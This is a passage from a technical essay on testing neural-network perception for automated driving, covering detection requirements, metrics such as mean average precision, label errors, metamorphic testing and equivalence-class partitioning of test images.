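Each requirement addresses a different danger. A car that misses a sign may drive into a junction without stopping. A car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. A car that misplaces a sign may obey one meant for other traffic, such as vehicles leaving a motorway.

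A stop sign is much easier to specify than a pedestrian because regulations fix its shape and colours, but classical requirements analysis still reveals problems. The first requirement averages over frames, while the vehicle's goal concerns whole signs. Suppose a car approaches at 15 metres per second with a camera that records ten frames per second. In the first two seconds it receives 20 frames and covers 30 of the 80 metres, leaving 50 metres in which it can still stop comfortably. If every frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the detector would miss the sign in more than half of the 20 frames about once in two billion approaches.

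Misses are not independent, however, because a branch or low sun can hide a sign for the whole approach. A detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth also reaches 95%. If a car with this detector meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it will drive past ten of them without detecting them. A better requirement would set a minimum number of detections for each sign before the car has to brake, or a time limit like the one Tuncali and colleagues use.

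The second requirement is ambiguous. It presumably means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of the frames that contain none. Read literally, it could also forbid false detections only when their probability exceeds 99%, which would allow a false detection in 98% of frames. Even the sensible reading permits up to 360 false detections an hour at ten frames per second. The decision software therefore has to ignore isolated detections, and someone has to specify how many consecutive detections it should require before treating a sign as real.

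### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next turns the three safety requirements into a single performance requirement, that the network detect stop signs with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A further requirement applies the same threshold under listed conditions, including rain, fog and damaged signs. Hawkins warns that developers must justify the threshold against each of the three safety requirements. Simple examples suggest that they could not, even though mean average precision reflects recall, precision and the fit of the boxes, and so seems to cover all three dangers.

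A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90. It therefore passes, but it misses twice as many signs as the first safety requirement allows.

A second detector finds all 900 signs in a test set and also draws 100 false boxes, spread evenly over its confidence scores. Its precision is 90% at every level of recall, so its average precision is again 0.90. If the test set has 5,000 frames without a sign and each false box falls in a different one, the false-alarm rate is 2%, twice the permitted level. With 50,000 empty frames, the rate is 0.2%, which is within the limit. The average precision is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the number of empty frames.

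Location is harder still, because intersection over union compares areas in the image and the third requirement is in metres. On a sign 75 centimetres wide, a box that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores 0.5 and places the sign 25 centimetres from its true position. A well-centred box with half the correct area also scores 0.5, but if the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the sign in the image, a sign at 80 metres will appear to be 113 metres away. To keep this error within 1.2 metres, an undersized box would need a score of about 0.97 at 80 metres and 0.80 at 10 metres.

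Hawkins asks developers to show that a box poor enough to violate the precision requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that every box violating the limit also violates the precision requirement. Otherwise a detector can meet the precision requirement while placing signs dangerously far from their true positions.

Mean average precision also summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, whereas the vehicle will run with one. It is reasonable for comparing candidate networks during development, but to judge safety, a developer would do better to fix the threshold and test the three requirements separately. The guide moves in this direction when it selects the final network by weighing false positives against false negatives.

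### People as the yardstick

Hawkins also requires the detector to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The evidence is that mean average precision stays at 0.90 or above until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. This shows how much haze the network tolerates, but comparing it with drivers would also require measuring how well people perform.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, made such measurements for a simpler task, deciding whether a photograph shows a car. Their principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. The requirement rests on what people can recognise, so it doesn't need a definition of a car.

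To apply the principle, they needed a scale for how much an image has changed. They used visual information fidelity, an existing measure of image quality that is 1 when a changed image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as information is lost. Their measure of visual change is 1 minus this value, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

About 2,000 people, recruited online, then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise. For each kind, five people judged each of 1,000 changed images, and five judged each original. Hu and colleagues set the limit of what a machine must tolerate at the point where people's accuracy dropped significantly. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the limit was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random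 shifts in colour.

Each limit yields two requirements. Within the limit, the network must be at least as accurate as on the original images, and its answers must stay as stable as they do under the smallest changes. A network can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. Under image compression, one of seven networks ranked second for keeping its accuracy but last for keeping its answers the same, which is another reason to be wary of a single score.

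None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this is weak evidence against them. For ResNet50, a widely used network, noise within the human limit reduced accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the measured drop plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. With that much uncertainty, a network had to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible for ResNet50 because it already scored 99.5% on clean images. A larger sample would have made the test fairer.

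In other respects the requirements are lenient. They compare the network with its own performance on unchanged images, so a network that recognises only a third of the originals can pass by recognising a third of the changed ones. A separate requirement has to set the minimum performance on unchanged images. A driver also watches a scene for longer than the fifth of a second the participants had, and would probably tolerate more frost or blur than they did.

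The limits do not carry over to other kinds of images either. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a dataset of small, blurry pictures. Hu and colleagues state that each combination of task, image source and type of change needs its own experiment. A pedestrian detector would therefore need new human data, although at a fifth of a second per judgement, collecting them would take far less time than labelling a training set.

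### Generating test images from written requirements

Recent work returns to preconditions and postconditions and uses image generators to link their wording to images. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements of the form "If … then the component shall …". For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, then the component shall not accelerate.

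The sentence is a deliberately weak version of the Virginia law against following too closely. Ten metres is closer than the law ever allows, and the sentence forbids acceleration without requiring the car to brake. Anything that violates the sentence therefore also violates the law, even though the sentence covers only part of what the law requires.

The method first uses software to label existing images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane". For driving images, the software takes these terms from a graph of the objects in the scene and their positions. Second, the method fine-tunes Flux, a text-to-image model, on the images that satisfy a precondition. Third, the fine-tuned Flux generates new images from the words of the precondition, and a short program checks the tested network's output against the postcondition. Fine-tuning was necessary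 because the unmodified Flux, given the same words, drew cars driving in the wrong direction and changed the camera height.

Mozumder and colleagues tried this on 23 requirements for four datasets covering handwritten digits, faces, everyday photographs and driving. The seven driving requirements all come from the Virginia code. The driving network under test turns a camera image directly into steering and acceleration, so it is not strictly a perception component. The same method would suit a perception component, with a postcondition such as "report a vehicle ahead".

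The generated images showed what the precondition describes in 91.9% of cases across the 19 requirements of the main experiment, according to separate networks trained to recognise the glossary terms. For driving, the average was 82.3%, with individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%. Some of the apparent mismatches were errors by these networks.

The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, with a false-positive rate below 11.5%. That rate is easy to misread because it is a share of all generated tests, not of the failures. One requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of its tests failed. The researchers inspected 30 of these failures and found that all showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the generated scenes were wrong and the network was right not to accelerate.

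They suspected that the generator had not learned the distance precisely, so they removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from its training data. After this, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image did not match the precondition either. The grounding problem now lies in the generator, because the meaning of "within 10 metres" depends on what the generator has learned. A person still has to look at the failures.

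Another failure exposed a weakness in the requirement. The network often did not slow down for a red or yellow light, and in the failing images the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the requirement. This is sensible requirements analysis, of the kind the interviewed engineers described, and it shows how a failed test can improve an incomplete specification. But it also improves the network's test results without changing the network, so someone other than the network's developers should probably decide whether 25 metres is far enough, based on the car's speed and braking distance.

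A successor, *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), looks for weaknesses that a requirement does not mention. It starts with images on which the network meets the requirement and changes only features that should not matter, such as the colour or type of the vehicle ahead. A second model compares the images that cause failures to find shared features, and the next round of changes concentrates on those. For the rule against accelerating within 10 metres of a vehicle, changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures. Teal was not on the researchers' original list of colours. Among vehicle types, trucks appeared in the most failures.

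Unlike a drop in average precision, these results show a developer which feature to investigate. They are valid only if the edited image still satisfies the precondition. Changing a car's colour does not change its apparent distance, but a truck is taller and wider than the car it replaces, so a tester should check that it still appears to be within 10 metres before attributing a failure to the network.

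## How is pass or fail decided without a complete specification?

A photograph of a foggy street can be used as a test only if someone has decided what the detector should report for it. The rule *d* ≤ 3*v* specified the correct output for the collision warning in advance, but a perception component has no such rule. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that this oracle problem is still a major bottleneck in validating automated driving, especially where complete labels are unavailable.

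Partial specifications settle some cases, such as the five-metre lamp post, but for the rest testers need something to compare the output with. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes ground truth, which describes the world perfectly, from a reference, which only has to be closer to the truth than the system under test. Outside a simulator, testers always work with a reference.

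### Human labels

Testers most often decide pass or fail by comparing the perception system's output with labels that people add to the recorded sensor data. The software that helps people label a frame can use later frames as well as earlier ones, while a detector in a moving car has only the current and earlier frames.

Even well-known datasets contain many label errors. KITTI, one of the three driving datasets in the Qualcomm study, had explicit published evidence of correctness. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 of its images for *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Annotators drew a box around every person they could find. For each box, 11 people judged whether it contained a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing. The probability that a box showed a pedestrian was the share who saw a human multiplied by the share who saw someone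 standing or walking. For example, if 10 of 11 saw a human and 9 of 11 saw someone walking, the probability was 0.74.

The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels for these images. Penquitt and colleagues found another 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 with a badly fitting one. These counts leave out people less than 25 pixels tall and regions that KITTI marks as deliberately unlabelled. There is no single rate of label errors, since the number of missing pedestrians ranges from 42 to 683 depending on the minimum size, the treatment of those regions and how sure the annotators had to be.

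Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 100 of them. A detector that finds all 1,000 has a measured precision of 90%, because its 100 extra boxes count as false alarms. A detector that misses the same 100 people gets a perfect score. The second result is more dangerous, and it is plausible because small and half-hidden people are hard for both annotators and detectors to find.

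A larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), shows how much labels can affect a detector's score. The study relabelled four datasets and tested six detectors against both the old and new labels. With the new labels, the mean average precision of one detector, YOLOv8-L, fell from 74.7% to 26.7% on KITTI and rose from 38.1% to 44.4% on Cityscapes, another street-scene dataset. Much of the fall on KITTI came from objects in the deliberately unlabelled regions, which the new labels include.

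The researchers conclude that the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable. On KITTI, however, Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, moved from fourth place to first. The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned to ignore what the dataset's annotators ignored. A fixed pass mark, such as a mean average precision of 0.90, is therefore meaningful only together with the rules used to label the test data.

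Better labels take a lot of work. In the 2025 study, drawing and checking a box took nearly four minutes of annotators' time. A less laborious procedure, in which 11 people judged only whether each box showed a pedestrian, introduced more errors than it removed.

### Simulators, other sensors and neighbouring frames

A simulator records the scene without annotators, but its record includes people hidden from every camera, such as someone behind a wall. The tester therefore has to decide how much of a person must be visible before a missing bounding box counts as a failure.

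On real roads, a second sensor can serve as the reference. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and compared both with the human labels. Both detectors found 28.4% of the pedestrians, only the camera found 13.7%, only the lidar found 20.8%, and neither found the remaining 37.1%.

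Suppose a tester had no labels and used the lidar detector to judge the camera detector. The camera detector missed 57.9% of the pedestrians, but the lidar detector would reveal only about a third of those misses. It would also make about a third of the camera detector's correct detections look like false alarms. The two detectors missed the same 37% of the pedestrians, compared with the 29% expected if their misses were independent.

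The figures may make these detectors seem to miss more people than they do. The count includes very distant people, and a detection had to overlap the label by more than 0.3 when seen from above. For a box 70 centimetres square, a position error of 40 centimetres counts as a miss.

A majority vote among several sensors could expose the one that disagrees. Hoss and colleagues note that this could cover billions of kilometres without human labelling, but in 2021 they found no published attempt on real vehicle data. A vote would still overlook people whom most of the sensors miss. Drones provide a more independent view, although trees and bridges block it in places. Pedestrians on a test track can also wear a backpack with a satellite receiver that locates them to within a few centimetres, but the backpack changes how they appear to the sensors under test.

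Comparing neighbouring frames can reveal detection errors without extra equipment. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in frames 1 to 10 and 12 to 20 of a recording with ten frames per second. It probably missed the same person in frame 11, since a person would not disappear for a tenth of a second. Someone walking also covers only about 15 centimetres between frames, so if their reported position jumps three metres, at least one of the two positions is wrong. A gap is not always an error, because a passing van can briefly hide a person. The comparison also cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame, because the output is then consistent.

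### Invariants and equivariants

Comparing neighbouring frames means comparing two outputs of the same detector. Metamorphic testing also does this, but the tester makes the second input by changing the first in a known way, then checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The rule that connects the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

Salay and Czarnecki define two kinds that suit perception. Let *F* be the component and *g* a change to the input. The change is an invariant of *F* if, for every input *x*,

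*F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*).

For example, adding snow to an image should not affect whether a component reports a pedestrian. For an equivariant, the output should change too, in a way given by a second function *g′*:

*F*(*g*(*x*)) = *g′*(*F*(*x*)).

Mirroring an image left to right is an equivariant for a detector that draws boxes. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a box spanning pixels 600 to 660 should move to pixels 1,260 to 1,320. An invariant is the special case in which the output transformation *g′* does not change the output.

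A complete specification would imply all these relations. When the specification is partial, they add constraints that a tester can check without knowing the right answer for either image. A violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. Passing is weaker evidence, because a detector that misses a person in a wheelchair in both sunshine and snow still satisfies the relation.

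Strict equality would also produce many false alarms, since almost any change to an image shifts the confidence scores slightly. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), a study of robot vision, sorts changes in confidence and box position into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large changes as violations. The researchers leave the exact limits to experts in each field and expect stricter ones where safety is at stake. Written relations often omit such limits. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), for example, ChatGPT proposed a relation for driving perception that altering the brightness "should not significantly change detected objects", so a tester has to replace "significantly" with a number.

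### Adding fog to a pedestrian image

Suppose a photograph taken in clear weather shows a pedestrian 30 metres away, and the detector finds the person with a confidence of 0.92. The tester adds artificial fog and runs the detector again. Fog does not change the pedestrian's position, so the relation between the two outputs is an invariant. The tester decides beforehand that the relation holds if the second output contains a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.5, in a box whose intersection over union with the first box is at least 0.5.

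Visibility in fog is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value. If the visibility is *V* metres, the share of contrast left at 30 metres is 0.05^(30/*V*). The table shows invented results for three densities of fog:

| Visibility | Contrast left at 30 m | Detector's output | Relation | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 64% | Pedestrian, confidence 0.81, box 3 pixels off | Holds | Pass |
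| 50 m | 17% | No pedestrian | Violated | Fail |
| 10 m | 0.01% | No pedestrian | Violated | None, because the test is invalid |

Comparing the outputs automatically does not distinguish the last two rows. At a visibility of 50 metres, a person can still see the pedestrian in the image, so the detector has failed. At 10 metres, the pedestrian has disappeared from the image, and a detector that still reported one would be guessing. The relation's assumption that the right answer stays the same is false at 10 metres because the fog has hidden the pedestrian.

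A fog setting can be valid for one pedestrian and invalid for another in the same image. At a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps only 0.25% of their contrast. The tester therefore has to judge each pedestrian separately.

One remedy is to add only as much of an effect as people tolerate, using limits like those Hu and colleagues measured. These limits are defined by how much the image visibly changes, because the same software setting can have opposite effects. Brightening, for example, makes objects easier to see in a dark image but harder to see in a bright one. But the experiment did not cover fog, and a limit for a whole image would not solve the problem of pedestrians at different distances. For now, a person should probably check the failing images.

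The invalid test still matters for safety because, in such dense fog, the perception component must report that it cannot detect objects far enough away. This reporting needs a separate requirement with its own tests.

### Traffic lights in artificial weather

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied metamorphic testing to traffic-light detectors on a large scale. It changed photographs in 12 ways. Seven imitate weather and camera problems, such as fog, rain and motion blur, and are invariants, meaning the detector's answer should stay the same. The other five alter the traffic lights themselves and are equivariants, meaning the answer should change to match. If TigAug turns a red light green, for example, the detector's answer should change from red to green.

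The researchers trained four common detectors on each of two public datasets, with about 46,500 images in total, and held back a sixth of the images for testing. On the changed test images, mean average precision fell by an average of 39.8% of its original value. For the detector YOLOv5 on the larger dataset, it fell from 0.615 to 0.422. The average drop was 50.3% for fog and 63.5% for motion blur.

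Part of this drop comes from unnatural images. Students inspected the changed images from the larger dataset and judged 27.9% of them unnatural on average. For seven of the 12 changes, including fog, the share was between 32% and 56%. The fog is a layer over the image at one fixed severity, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. When the researchers removed the unnatural images, the original detectors' performance fell by less. Generating an image took 0.88 seconds on average, but the inspection took two person-months, so the method saves less human work than the generation time suggests.

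Very small changes avoid most of this difficulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) tested five detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving system, on subtly changed lidar data. Removing just two points could noticeably reduce detection performance. Two missing points are unlikely to hide an obstacle unless it reflected only a handful of points.

### From a verdict on each image to a verdict on a set

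Lu and colleagues compared mean average precision over whole test sets instead of passing or failing each changed image, partly because that measure tolerates small shifts in the bounding boxes. Mean average precision requires labels for the original images, so they gave up one of the main advantages of metamorphic testing. They reported how far performance fell but did not set a limit beyond which a detector fails.

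A requirement such as "correct in at least 95% of frames" needs a verdict on a set, because no single frame can confirm or refute it. Each frame still gets its own verdict first. If a share *p* of *n* frames is correct, a common rule is that the component passes if

*p* − 1.645 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) ≥ 0.95.

The subtracted term allows for chance in the choice of frames and gives roughly 95% confidence in a pass. With 960 correct frames out of 1,000 (96%), the left side is 0.9498, so the component narrowly fails. A larger sample makes the subtracted term smaller. The formula assumes that the frames are independent, which neighbouring frames of a drive are not.

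Label errors do not average out in the same way. In a strict count that included only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, Penquitt and colleagues found 2,229 objects missing from Cityscapes' 62,649 labels. A perfect detector would find these objects too, so 3.4% of its boxes would count as false alarms, and it would fail a 2% limit however many images the tester used.

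Metamorphic tests are less sensitive to this problem. A missing label lowers the score on both the clear and the foggy version of an image, so much of the error cancels when the tester compares the two scores. The stability requirement of Hu and colleagues needs no labels because it only compares the network's answers before and after the change.

As with the stop-sign detector, a verdict on a set should separate different kinds of error. According to Hoss and colleagues, manufacturers should report at least the false-negative and false-positive rates under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

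### Should a standard accept an error rate?

Any pass mark below 100% accepts some known errors, whereas ISO 26262 treats every known software error as removable.

One argument for accepting an error rate is that ordinary software has one too. Salay and Czarnecki note that programs contain bugs and that ISO 26262 does not focus on measuring how often they cause failures. A measured rate at least gives the safety engineer a number to work with. Some disagreements with the labels are also unavoidable, because repairing a detector cannot make it right about a figure on which people are evenly split. When experts answered "maybe" to whether a box showed a pedestrian, the 2025 KITTI annotators' answers put the average probability of a pedestrian at 0.48.

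The rest of the vehicle can also compensate for some errors. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when a pedestrian detector has low confidence, a programmed rule should treat every object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The car may be needlessly cautious around a litter bin, but it will not ignore a person just because the detector's confidence was low. The rule does not help if the detector misclassifies a person with high confidence.

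The main argument against this is that a network's errors are not random in the way hardware failures are. A worn-out chip affects one car, but if a network misses people with large umbrellas, every car with the same software will tend to miss them, and the error rate will depend on how often it rains. A low average error rate can therefore hide a group of people whom the system almost never detects. For this reason, Salay and Czarnecki want high-risk situations to make up more of the dataset, so that the network makes fewer errors in them.

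Accepting an error rate can also become an excuse to stop improving. When Lu and colleagues added changed images to the training data, mean average precision on the changed test images rose by an average of 67.5%, with little effect on the original ones. The detectors' earlier error rate was therefore not a fixed limit, although part of the gain may come from learning to handle artificial weather.

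The arguments in favour show that nobody can reasonably demand zero errors on every possible image, but not that any particular error is acceptable. A developer could set a statistical limit on errors for the whole test set and keep a list of cases in which a single miss means failure, such as a pedestrian in plain view, in daylight, directly in the car's path. Because retraining can make a network fail cases it used to pass, each new version would have to pass the whole list again.

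## Can images be divided into equivalence classes?

An error limit is of little use until the tester has decided which images it applies to. Choosing test inputs for the collision warning was easy because six equivalence classes, with one example each, covered the main cases. A tester of a pedestrian detector could also treat "pedestrian at night in rain" as a class and pick one photograph to represent it. This makes sense only if the detector's result on that photograph indicates its results on the rest of the class.

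### When do classes help?

The simplest alternative is random testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the whole range without forming any classes. Myers called this "probably the poorest" way to design tests. *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared random testing with class-based testing in simulations. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), many researchers were surprised that class-based testing was only marginally better at exposing faults for the same number of tests.

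Two formulas explain why. If a program fails on a share θ of all inputs, *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability

*P*(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)^*n*.

If the tester instead divides the inputs into classes and runs *n*ᵢ tests in class *i*, where a share θᵢ of the inputs fail, the probability is

*P*(classes) = 1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ)^*n*ᵢ,

where ∏ means multiplying over all classes. Suppose there are 100 classes of equal size, the tester runs 100 tests, and the program fails on 1% of all inputs. Random testing then finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, wherever the failing inputs are. With one test per class, their location matters:

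| Location of the failing inputs | One test per class | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| One class, which fails entirely | 100% | 63% |
| Two classes, each failing on half its inputs | 75% | 63% |
| Ten classes, each failing on a tenth of its inputs | 65% | 63% |
| Every class, each failing on 1% of its inputs | 63% | 63% |

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) proves the general rule behind this table. When all classes have the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing never does worse than random testing, and it does equally well when the failures are spread evenly across the classes.

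Classes of unequal size can do much worse than random testing. Suppose one class holds 90% of the inputs and all the failures, and the other 99 classes share the rest. With one test per class, only the test from the largest class can find a failure, with a probability of 1.1%. Chen and his co-workers proved that allocating tests in proportion to class size is the only method that is never worse than random testing, whatever the program. In programs with deliberately inserted errors, a version of this method with equal-sized classes beat random testing by an average of about 7.5%.

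In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) looked for conditions that would give classes a greater advantage over random testing. They first varied the simulations of Duran and Ntafos, in which most classes rarely failed and a few almost always did. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as classes in every variation. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as one test from each of 25 classes, so forming the classes is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than running seven more tests.

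Dividing inputs into classes had a clear advantage only when it led to extra tests where failures were likely. Uniform behaviour within a class mattered less than Hamlet and Taylor had expected. When they widened the range of failure rates in the bad classes from 90–100% to 20–100%, the effectiveness of the classes fell by at most 22%. This is encouraging for perception, where nobody can expect uniform classes but some conditions are clearly harder than others.

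They also showed why a tester cannot simply look for perfectly uniform classes. Their argument can be applied to a detector by sorting all images by what they show and what the detector reports. One class contains every image of a pedestrian the detector finds, and another contains every image of a pedestrian it misses. Both classes are perfectly uniform, but to pick a test from the class of missed pedestrians, the tester must already have found a failure.

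All these calculations give the probability of finding at least one failure, which is a sensible aim when a program rarely fails. But if a detector misses 20% of pedestrians, a random sample of 20 pedestrians has a 99% chance of including at least one that it misses. The tester then needs to know where the misses are concentrated and how frequent they are there.

### Classes that people can name

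The most obvious way to form classes is by conditions that people can describe:

1. Choose the conditions that might matter, such as distance, light and clothing.
2. Divide each condition into values, such as day, dusk and night.
3. Assign every pedestrian in the test set to one value of each condition.
4. Run the detector and count the misses separately for each class.

The assignment is harder than it looks, because few datasets record such conditions. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, uses simple measurements instead. The table lists six of his classes, with hypothetical examples of images that each measurement could misplace:

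| Class | Measurement | Image it could misplace |
|---|---|---|
| Night or low light | Average brightness, share of dark pixels | A black lorry filling the view at noon |
| Hidden by a vehicle | Person's box near or overlapping a vehicle's | Someone standing in front of a parked car |
| Small or distant | Height of the person's box or its share of the image | Someone nearby of whom only the head is visible |
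| Motion blur | Lack of sharp edges | A street in fog |
| Glare or backlight | Share of bright pixels, high contrast | Snow in sunshine |
| Dense crowd | Number of detected people | A crowd that the detector mostly misses |

The last example is the most troublesome because, if the count comes from the detector under test, its worst failures in crowds will not appear in the results for crowds. The classes also overlap, since a distant pedestrian at night belongs to two of them. Treating every combination of conditions as its own class would remove the overlap, but six yes-or-no conditions already give 64 combinations.

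The list of conditions also can't be known to be complete. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that people can describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a driving system is designed for, only coarsely, and that it is practically impossible to determine all the properties that matter. New properties also emerge over time. When electric scooters appeared, many datasets contained none, and a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians.

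### Is performance uniform within a class?

Researchers can test this directly in a simulator by changing one condition and holding everything else fixed. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes such an experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team trained a DeepLabv3+ network to mark which pixels belong to pedestrians. They placed a pedestrian at many positions in the same scene and measured the intersection over union of the marked and true pixels at each position.

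The network did better on nearby pedestrians, as expected. But the results were not symmetric across the scene, so something other than distance also affected them. A class such as "pedestrian at 20 metres" would therefore have contained both good and bad positions, even with the same scene and network. The researchers warn that weak performance under one condition may come from several conditions, such as location, contrast and occlusion, acting together.

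Real photographs make it even harder to tell which condition is responsible. *SeFaR* avoids this problem by editing one feature at a time, such as the colour of a vehicle. Without such edits, a tester has to separate the conditions statistically. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares the miss rates of eight detectors for pedestrians with different leg and elbow positions, body orientations and hidden joints. It then checks whether the differences persist among pedestrians whose bounding boxes have a similar height.

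An invented example shows why that check is necessary. Suppose a detector misses 10% of large pedestrians and 40% of small ones, regardless of pose. If 20% of the walking pedestrians in the test set are small, the detector misses 16% of walking pedestrians. If 60% of the standing pedestrians are small, it misses 28% of standing pedestrians. A tester who compared only the poses would conclude that the detector has trouble with standing pedestrians, and the developers might collect thousands of images of them that don't help.

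The choice of classes can also leave out the pedestrians most at risk. Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons dataset, which excludes people who appear very small or are heavily hidden. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which evaluates 44 trained networks, argues that this subset can leave out particularly safety-critical pedestrians and that a realistic evaluation should concentrate on people close to the vehicle. Someone stepping out from behind a van five metres ahead may be excluded because they are mostly hidden, but the car still has to brake. A class based on how soon the car could reach a person would be more useful for safety than one based on how hard the person is to detect.

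### Searching for weak subsets

Instead of guessing which classes are weak, a tester can let software search for them. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, combine such a search with conditions that experts choose in advance:

1. Experts list conditions and their values, for example from a description of the ODD.
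2. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigns each object in the test set to these values.
3. The network under test processes the images, and the software records whether it was right about each object.
4. A search program called SliceLine goes through all single values and all pairs of values, and ranks the resulting subsets by error rate and size.
5. The software corrects the error rates for CLIP's mistakes, discards subsets whose labels are too unreliable, and ranks the subsets again.
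6. It merges the two rankings.

The correction is important because wrong labels make a weak subset look better than it is. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people in dark clothes and 10% of everyone else. If only 70% of the people whom CLIP labels "dark clothes" really wear them, the measured miss rate for that label is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%. If CLIP is right about 90% of the others, the measured rate for them is 13%. Gannamaneni and his co-workers recover the true rate from

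*e*(true) = (*e*₁ · *q*₂ − *e*₂ · (1 − *q*₁)) / (*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the measured error rates with and without the label, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of objects that CLIP labelled correctly in each group. Here this gives (0.31 × 0.9 − 0.13 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 40%. People need to check only 60 samples per value to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₂.

The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. This is doubtful for pedestrians, because a dark, distant figure is hard for both to recognize. The experiments also showed that the assumption does not always hold. A full correction exists but would take extensive human effort.

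The researchers tested the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits that already has reliable labels. The image classifier under test had to recognise that each picture showed a person. It was right 94.44% of the time, but wrong for 69% of the women wearing hats, apparently because it classified the hat instead of the person. The 2,947 pictures of women wearing hats made up 1.5% of the collection but accounted for about 18% of the errors. The estimated error rate for this subset was 38% with CLIP's uncorrected labels and 61% after the correction.

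Hamlet and Taylor found classes most useful in this situation, where many failures are concentrated in a small part of the input. But the class is not uniform, so a tester who picked a single picture of a woman in a hat would have had a 31% chance of seeing a correct answer and moving on.

Other search methods start from the errors and look for images that resemble one another in a network's internal representation. One such method, Spotlight, produced a subset of 4,050 portraits with an error rate of 92%, which is nearly uniform. But Spotlight doesn't describe the subsets it finds, and the researchers could not easily tell from the pictures what set this one apart. Hamlet and Taylor compare drawing classes around known faults to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. Such a subset may reveal a weakness that no expert had listed, but developers can't collect more examples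 until someone works out what to look for.

Any search through many subsets will also turn up some that look weak by chance. Nine conditions with two values each give 18 single values and 144 pairs, or 162 subsets. If a detector performed equally well on all of them, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about eight. A developer should therefore confirm each suspected weakness on new images before acting on it.

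Portraits are also easier to label than street scenes. Gannamaneni's team applied the method to networks trained on road and railway images too, but first had to crop each pedestrian from the scene and filter the crops by size. Earlier work found that CLIP labelled pedestrians in the Cityscapes dataset less accurately than celebrities, because of poor light, complex poses and occlusion.

### Splitting a class when a test contradicts it

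Developers of automated vehicles often discover on the road that two situations they considered equivalent are not. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, make this part of the method. They regard a class as merely "believed" equivalent until a test contradicts it. Formally, a function shows believed equivalence on a set of tests if any two tests with the same value in every category also get the same evaluation. The procedure is as follows:

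1. Experts choose categories and their values, such as "time: day or night" and "vehicle ahead: yes or no". Each image has exactly one value per category.
2. The tester runs the available tests. The belief stands as long as all tests in a class get the same verdict.
3. When a new test gets a different verdict, the developers decide whether the function is wrong or the class is too coarse.
4. If the function is wrong, they change it until the verdicts agree.
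5. If the class is too coarse, they either cut one value into two or add a new category.
6. They add tests for any required combinations that the refinement has left empty.

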